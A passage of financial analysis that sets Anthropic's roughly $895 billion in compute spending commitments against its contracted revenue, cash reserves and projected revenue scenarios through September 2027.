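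Of the $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion, almost a quarter, depends on conditions or can be terminated. Anthropic will also make the payments over as long as two decades. But Kahn reports that at the end of June it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, roughly 1 percent of what it has since committed to spend. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

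Anthropic is trying to narrow this gap by offering lower token prices to companies that commit to a minimum spend for several years. These contracts make revenue more predictable but also reduce it, and the discounts were part of the $600 million reduction in the September quarter. The short notice period in the SpaceX agreements also helps, because Anthropic can stop paying its largest monthly bill by the end of May 2027 if demand falls.

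Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the twelve months to September 2027, an average of $17.5 billion a quarter. Cape Fear Advisors projected revenue for the same period under two scenarios. If revenue keeps growing at the September quarter's pace, it would total $193.6 billion, and the payments would equal 36% of it. If growth slows sharply, revenue would total $81.7 billion, and the payments would equal 85% of it, leaving 15% for salaries and other costs.

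Anthropic could survive a bad year, because at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the payments due over those twelve months. Several bad years would be much harder to survive, because most of the $895.4 billion is due later.
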